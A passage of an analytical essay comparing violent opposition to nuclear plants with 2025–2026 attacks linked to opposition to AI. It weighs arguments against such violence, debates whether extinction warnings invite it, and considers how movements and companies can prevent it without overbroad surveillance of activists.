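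Work stopped soon afterwards and never resumed. In 1984 a new Socialist government included Lemóniz in a national moratorium on nuclear construction, and the plant never opened, although its first reactor was nearly finished.

Lemóniz is the best case for the view that killing can stop a technology. Work stopped soon after Pascual's death, and a company can hardly finish a reactor if its engineers fear for their lives. But the moratorium also halted reactors elsewhere in Spain, including two well-advanced ones at Valdecaballeros, where ETA had not killed anyone. Spain had planned more nuclear plants than it needed, and the electricity companies were deep in debt. The killings probably brought the project's end forward, and they may have made it harder for a government to reverse that outcome. No one can know whether Lemóniz would have opened without the killings, because the marches, the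 murders and the financial crisis all came within a few years of one another.

Opponents of Superphénix, an experimental French reactor near Lyon, failed to stop its construction either peacefully or by force. In July 1977 about 60,000 people marched towards the site. Some fought with police, and a police grenade killed Vital Michalon, a young physics teacher. In January 1982 attackers fired on the unfinished plant. They caused little damage and hurt nobody, and construction continued. In 2003 Chaïm Nissim, who had since served as a Green member of Geneva's parliament, admitted taking part in the attack. He said he had wanted to stop the reactor without injuring anyone.

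Superphénix began supplying electricity in 1986 but was often out of service. France's highest administrative court annulled its operating licence in February 1997 after a legal challenge by opponents. That June the new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, whose coalition included the Greens, announced that the reactor would close. Its cost and faults made the decision easier, and the attack fifteen years earlier played no visible part.

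| Plant | Outcome | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Wyhl | Never built | None |
| Lemóniz | Nearly finished, never opened | Five people killed by ETA; one ETA member, shot during an attack on the site; one protester, shot by a Civil Guard at a related demonstration |
| Superphénix | Opened in 1986, closed in the late 1990s | One protester, killed by police |

The table cannot show which method works, because the three projects were in countries with very different politics. The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt argued in 1986 that such differences explain much of what anti-nuclear movements achieved. In West Germany, protesters could appeal to independent courts and to state governments that had to worry about local voters. The French government was more centralised and gave its opponents fewer ways to delay a project, which may be why Superphénix opened and Wyhl did not.

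Even if ETA's killings did stop the Lemóniz nuclear plant, they stopped only one plant at a fixed site. Spain got its electricity from other power stations, and France went on opening reactors across the border. Stopping one plant was enough for people who wanted no reactor on the Basque coast, but people who fear a technology that could kill everyone no matter where it is built would have to stop it everywhere.

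## How opponents of advanced AI have responded to violence in their cause

People who marched against the Lemóniz nuclear plant had to decide what to say about killings by others who wanted it stopped. Opponents of advanced AI have faced a similar problem since late 2025, although attacks in their cause have so far been much less deadly. Their best-known leaders have condemned the attacks, and some have argued at length that they cannot work. Critics reply that the movement's own warnings help cause the violence.

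### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

Sam Kirchner, a 27-year-old electrical engineer, co-founded Stop AI as a nonviolent group. In November 2025 Stop AI announced that he had assaulted a member who would not give him access to the group's money, and that it had expelled him. Kirchner told one friend, the last time they saw each other, that it was too late for nonviolence, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. He then disappeared. His friends warned the police that OpenAI's employees might be in danger, and the company locked down its headquarters. He does not seem to have attacked anyone there.

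Early on 6 April 2026, someone shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. The attacker left a note that read "No data centers." Days earlier, Gibson had backed a data centre in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood that had already suffered industrial pollution, as Wu reported in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*. Gibson went to a council meeting that evening, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*.

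On 10 April an attacker started a small fire at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, again without injuring anyone. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. Prosecutors accuse him of attempted murder and say he wrote of humanity's "impending extinction". His lawyer said he had publicly supported peaceful measures and had acted because of "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm", according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were looking for a woman they thought might have helped him.

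Two days after the fire, two people allegedly shot at Altman's house from a car. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had meant to target him. In an earlier case that drew less attention, police in Illinois arrested a man in February who was accused of threatening to murder a data-centre developer, according to Bokhari (2026).

| Incident | Reported grievance | Latest known state of the case |
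|---|---|---|
| Kirchner's disappearance, November 2025 | Extinction | Still missing in July 2026, according to Omni |
| Threat in Illinois, February 2026 | A planned data centre | One arrest |
| Attack on Gibson's home, 6 April 2026 | A planned data centre | Attacker still unknown in July 2026, according to Omni |
| Attack on Altman's home, 10 April 2026 | Extinction | The accused pleaded not guilty in May and also faces federal charges; a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) |
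| Shots at Altman's house, 12 April 2026 | Unknown | Two arrests |

Other cases are only loosely connected to AI. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* mentions an Italian influencer whom police arrested over an alleged plot inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a campaign against modern technology. It also mentions two self-described "ecofascists" who complained about "AI slop" (poor-quality AI-generated material) but attacked a San Diego mosque, which shows that AI was not their main grievance.

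People who fear extinction want something different from people who object to a data centre, although commentators often list all these incidents together. Building the data centre in another city would give a resident of Martindale-Brightwood most of what she wants, but it would not help someone who fears that AI will kill everyone. Many other people are angry about AI because it may take their work. Fortune described these grievances as broad and overlapping, and a single person can hold all of them. But only the attack on Altman's home and the fears about Kirchner clearly involve the belief that AI will cause human extinction.

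### Why private violence would not stop AI

In an April 2026 essay that also defends lawful force, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that private violence is futile because nobody in the industry is indispensable. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, he wrote, Google would replace him. If Google's founders ended all its AI research, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips that company would have bought. Yudkowsky also thinks no single researcher holds the secret to superintelligence, because whatever one fails to discover, another will discover a few months later.

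The Hassabis example is a good one. A respected leader who stopped voluntarily and explained why would probably do more to slow the industry than one who was attacked. If even his resignation would not stop the industry, an attack on him is very unlikely to.

Yudkowsky's second argument is that the danger does not shrink in proportion to the effort people put into reducing it. Blocking one coal-fired power station does the climate a little good, and an opponent of abortion who gets one state to ban it may see a thousand fewer abortions a year. But Yudkowsky wrote that if somebody shut down 5% of AI research, everyone would still die, only slightly later. The delay would be less than 5%, because researchers work in parallel and adding or removing some of them changes the pace by less than their share.

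The argument shows less than Yudkowsky claims, because dying slightly later is still better than dying sooner. If a catastrophe is going to kill eight billion people, postponing it by a week gives them about 150 million more years of life in total, and governments might reach an agreement during that week. So an attack that reliably delayed the whole industry would have some value, and Yudkowsky's two arguments show only that such a delay is unlikely and would be short. To show that an attack does more harm than good, he also has to count the ways it could bring the catastrophe closer.

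He compares people who expect violence to help with a parent who kills puppies because his child has cancer. Killing them won't cure her, however sure he is of the diagnosis. One reader objected that the comparison is unfair because Altman has some influence over AI, while puppies have nothing to do with cancer. A fairer comparison would be a man who attacks cigarette smokers to keep his daughter's cancer from returning. He is right that smoking is linked to cancer, but he has not asked whether his attacks would help her. An attacker who reasons that Altman is part of the race, and that removing him would slow it, makes the same mistake.

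Yudkowsky also tells young people who fear AI to notice who is goading them. Some supporters of faster AI development taunt opponents for their restraint, and he argues that they would be afraid to do this if they thought violence would slow AI down. This is good advice about whom to trust, but it is weaker evidence that violence would fail, because people who taunt strangers online may just want to win an argument and may not have thought about the consequences.

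### Backlash, secrecy and lost cooperation

The essay *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* describes harms that the futility argument leaves out. It lists eighteen reasons to expect that violence against AI developers would make extinction more likely. Many of them concern the reactions of frightened companies, which would keep more of their research secret, cancel outside audits and weaken protection for whistleblowers. Employees, who are best placed to notice a danger, would be the least able to speak about it because raising concerns would make them look like security risks. Executives who feared for their lives might also rush development, hoping that a technological lead would make them safe.

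The essay also predicts that violence would lead politicians to refuse to meet anyone they associated with the attackers, and to leave decisions to defence agencies that work in secret. China would stop dealing with any movement linked to private violence, which would end the already slim chance of an agreement with the United States. Cautious young researchers would avoid a field with a violent reputation, leaving the bolder ones.

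The arguments about secrecy seem the most convincing, because they assume only that people act to protect themselves. Others are guesses, including the essay's claim that a single violent act would "likely permanently brand the entire movement as extremist". Yet hundreds of people were volunteering for PauseAI each week in September 2026, five months after the attack on Altman's home. That single attack injured nobody, so it is a weak test of the claim, and a killing might well have had the predicted effect.

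Opinion polls also have not shown whether the attacks made people more afraid of AI or less willing to listen to its opponents. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, reports that 52% of Americans worry about AI, but that figure concerns the technology and cannot show how the attacks changed opinion. To measure that, pollsters would need to have asked the same questions about both AI and the campaigners shortly before and after April.

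A reader of the essay, who condemned violence, thought it would not dissuade anyone drawn to violence. He pointed out that small groups sometimes have advantages over large states. He also expected a violent faction to separate from the mainstream, as radical environmental groups had, and he thought those groups had done little damage to ordinary climate campaigners. Research on radical flanks is mixed but gives him some support.

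Another commenter complained that such essays get no useful criticism, because people who support terrorism are unlikely to reply. The essay's author admitted asking two AI systems for objections. One advised setting out the best case for violence, but the author refused for fear that someone would quote it out of context. That caution is understandable, but it means the essay gives eighteen arguments against violence and none for it. A reader who has already thought of a reply to one of them may trust the rest less.

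### What if it worked?

Many people find it chilling when a writer spends several pages on why an attack would fail and only a line or two on why it would be wrong. After Yudkowsky's essay appeared, some asked whether he would favour terrorism if it were a practical way to stop AI. He denied having said so and pointed them to his older essay on why ends don't justify means among humans. The objection is still fair against anyone who opposes violence only because they expect it to fail, since they might stop opposing it if they came to think it would work.

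Giving a practical reason against violence doesn't show that someone has no moral objection to it. Most people who don't steal from their neighbours think theft is wrong and also expect that they would be caught. If one of them mentions only the police, that doesn't show that she would steal if she could get away with it. She may be talking to a person who has stopped listening to moral arguments. After the attacks, some AI safety researchers gave this reason for arguing on practical grounds. They said that trying to murder Altman was evil for the usual reasons, but that people considering terrorism would not find this persuasive.

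For someone who accepts the conditions on self-defence, assuming that an attack would succeed removes only one obstacle to justifying it. The attacker would still have to show that the victim was liable to be killed and that no less harmful means would work. Most people who are not pacifists will admit that killing is permissible in some imagined emergency, such as the one involving the guard and the infected man, and they should say so openly if asked. But this does not commit them to any view about killing a real executive, because the emergency was designed to remove every doubt that exists in his case.

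Arguing first that violence would fail also has a practical drawback, because a list of obstacles can look like a list of problems to solve. Within the first few comments on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, a reader who did not want violence was suggesting which obstacles did not apply. A frightened person who trusts his own cleverness could do the same in private, with nobody to correct him. A moral refusal gives him nothing to solve, so campaigners have good reason to state it first and then add the practical arguments for anyone who rejects it.

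The moral refusal of violence is also the only argument that clearly applies to the Gibson case. Yudkowsky's claims that researchers are replaceable and that the danger is worldwide do not fit a dispute over one site, where intimidation might sometimes stop a project. Even if it had worked in Indianapolis, it would have been wrong, because the attacker endangered a child and tried to use fear to settle a question that residents were still debating in public meetings.

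### Whether warnings of extinction invite violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has long warned that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise vulnerable people, and the Altman case gave that warning more weight. People who tell a lonely twenty-year-old that a few named companies are about to kill him and his family should not be surprised if he does something desperate.

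Two philosophers had made a more general version of the criticism before any of the attacks. In his 2021 column *The Hinge of History*, the utilitarian Peter Singer warned that comparing present problems with human extinction can make them seem almost insignificant, and can make almost any act that improves the odds of survival seem justified. He recalled that Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism to excuse their crimes. He did not accuse anyone working on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) of wanting atrocities, but noted that Marx had not foreseen a terror in his name either. Émile Torres, who once worked on existential risk and became one of the field's fiercest critics, argued in *Against Longtermism* the same year that people who give weight to trillions of possible future lives could use them to justify terrible harm to those alive now.

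Singer and Torres describe a real temptation to justify harming people by the size of a danger, and the earlier arithmetic about expected lives shows how it works. But they mainly criticize a philosophy that gives great weight to the distant future, and few people who fear AI need that philosophy, because the death of everyone now alive would be bad enough. Their criticism is a reason to distrust anyone who moves directly from the size of a danger to a licence to harm people, but not a reason to ignore the danger. Torres also wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence.

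Yudkowsky answers the complaint about rhetoric by saying that a claim doesn't become false because someone might use it to argue for violence. He mocks the idea that a disaster is physically impossible if the prospect of it could inspire an attack. He also thinks people should not let a disturbed stranger decide what they may discuss. If warnings about AI are true, silence from those who understand the danger would make the catastrophe harder to prevent by lawful means.

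Warnings about AI would continue even if its opponents stopped making them. After the attack on Altman's home, people on X pointed out that AI executives have often said the technology could cause disaster, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Altman wrote in a blog post about the attack that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). He also suggested that a critical profile of him in the *New Yorker* might have contributed to the attack. If a magazine profile can count as a cause of violence, so can almost any public criticism of a powerful person.

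One attack is weak evidence about the warning that came before it. Suppose fifty million people hear that AI may kill everyone, and one in twenty-five million responds with violence. There would be two attacks, even though nearly everyone who heard the warning remained nonviolent. The accused man's lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis, ABC7 San Francisco reported in July. If she is right, he might have feared something else in another year.

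A critic can answer that even two attacks are too many, and that a more careful warning might have led to only one. This seems right. The truth of a claim about the technology does not excuse every way of expressing it. "This system could kill everyone" describes a danger, but "these people are murderers" assigns guilt, and "there is no time left" implies that lawful methods are useless. When Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter ended his hunger strike in 2025, he wrote of a "malignant conspiracy" against the human race that "corrupt and inept governments" were protecting, according to Morgan. Reichstadter practises nonviolence, but someone who accepted this description without sharing his discipline would have little reason to write to a legislator.

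Taunting opponents of AI for their restraint may be at least as dangerous as warning of catastrophe. According to the criminal complaint, the document that police found on Moreno-Gama said that if he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example" and show his sincerity. No court has tested that evidence. If he wrote it, he had accepted the taunts' premise that people prove they believe in a catastrophe by being willing to hurt someone over it.

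### Preventing violence inside a movement

Agustín Covarrubias is co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people in the field should now consider how to keep its debates from pushing anyone towards extremism. He did not think it appropriate to blame the AI safety community for the attacks. These positions are consistent, since trying to prevent extremism does not imply responsibility for the attacks.

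Kirchner's case shows what a group can do and how little time it may have. Stop AI's members kept him from the money, reported the assault, and told the police they were worried about AI developers' safety. When they met him later that day, he accepted responsibility, and they did not think he was an immediate threat. On 21 November they found his home unlocked and empty, so they alerted the large AI companies and warned the public. They seem to have done all they owed to the people he might have harmed. Some of them must have found it painful to report a friend to the police and to companies they were trying to shut down.

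Expelling someone protects the group and shows newer members that the rule is serious, but it also cuts him off from people who might have argued with him or noticed that he was getting worse. A movement can reduce this isolation by keeping one or two trusted people in touch with anyone it removes, contacting his family, and helping him find a doctor if he is ill. Moreno-Gama's parents said they had been trying to get him effective treatment before the attack, according to SFist. If their account is correct, faster psychiatric care might have done more to prevent it than any change in how activists talk about AI.

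Far more members are angry but not dangerous, and training can help them. Before the Nashville sit-ins of 1960, the Methodist minister James Lawson ran workshops in which students practised sitting still while others insulted and shoved them. The students learned how they would react before they met a real mob, and those who could not stay calm could take on other work. Groups that block doors need such rehearsals, though groups that only march in London may not.

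People also need some reason to believe that lawful methods can succeed. On the day of the attack on Gibson's home, Maine's House of Representatives voted to block most new data centres in the state until November 2027, according to Wu. In Indianapolis, organisers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councillors that month to expect a fight at the next election. By December, opponents of data centres were campaigning against sitting councillors, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). They may lose, but unlike Gibson's attacker, they are making arguments that councillors can answer and putting the dispute to a vote.

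Tech Policy Press recommended strengthening democracy to reduce violence against technology. That is worth doing for other reasons, and it should help with people who object that they weren't consulted about a data centre. It may do less for someone who believes everyone will be dead in two years, since he may consider even a perfectly fair election too slow. He needs to see faster lawful action, such as a court order or an emergency halt, before he will believe that waiting is reasonable.

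### Research on extremism and the surveillance of protest

Researchers on terrorism have usually asked how terrorists might use AI. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* argues that this work is still needed but has drawn attention away from what happens when AI itself is the target. In *War Against Technology* (2026), Mauro Lubrano describes anti-technology extremism as decades old but increasingly visible in sabotage and terrorist attacks across Europe and North America. His timeline of recent incidents begins with an arson attack by an anarchist cell in November 2025.

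Tech Policy Press makes the stronger claim that opposition to technology used to accompany some other ideology, such as ecofascism or radical environmentalism, but AI is now turning it into "a distinct worldview" that can lead to violence on its own. The Altman case may fit that description, but the others fit it poorly. The note in Indianapolis mentioned only data centres, and the mosque attackers had an older hatred. A label that covers all these cases is useful if it helps police notice a pattern, but the cases may not share one.

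The label could also spread to people who have done nothing wrong. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies security threats, found that some of the most threatening language about AI arises in disputes over local data centres. Those disputes also involve thousands of residents who complain at town halls about noise and electricity bills. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Lubrano warns against treating legitimate concerns about technology mainly as security threats. His warning is harder to dismiss than the same complaint from an activist because he takes the danger of further attacks seriously.

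In September 2026 Krištopaitytė reported that Anthropic was developing a system to track anti-AI activists. A company whose staff face threats has a duty to protect them, and reading public posts for threats of violence is an ordinary part of that. But violence is so rare that such a system can list far more harmless people than attackers. If 100,000 people oppose AI online and five of them are planning an attack, a system that catches all five and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will list about 1,005 people. About 99.5% of them will be harmless, and some will be the company's most effective critics.

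Police and companies can reduce this problem by looking for threats and preparations instead of opinions, deleting the records of people they clear, and letting an outsider check how they use the system. With these limits, they would miss an attacker who says nothing in advance, but wider surveillance might miss him too, and it has often been misused. The FBI tapped Martin Luther King Jr.'s telephones for years, although he was the country's best-known advocate of nonviolence, and in 1964 it sent him an anonymous letter that appeared to urge him to kill himself.

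Surveillance of lawful protesters could also deprive companies of the warnings they most need. The police learned that Kirchner might be dangerous because his fellow activists told them. Activists will be slower to give such warnings if they expect the police or an AI company to use whatever they say against them.
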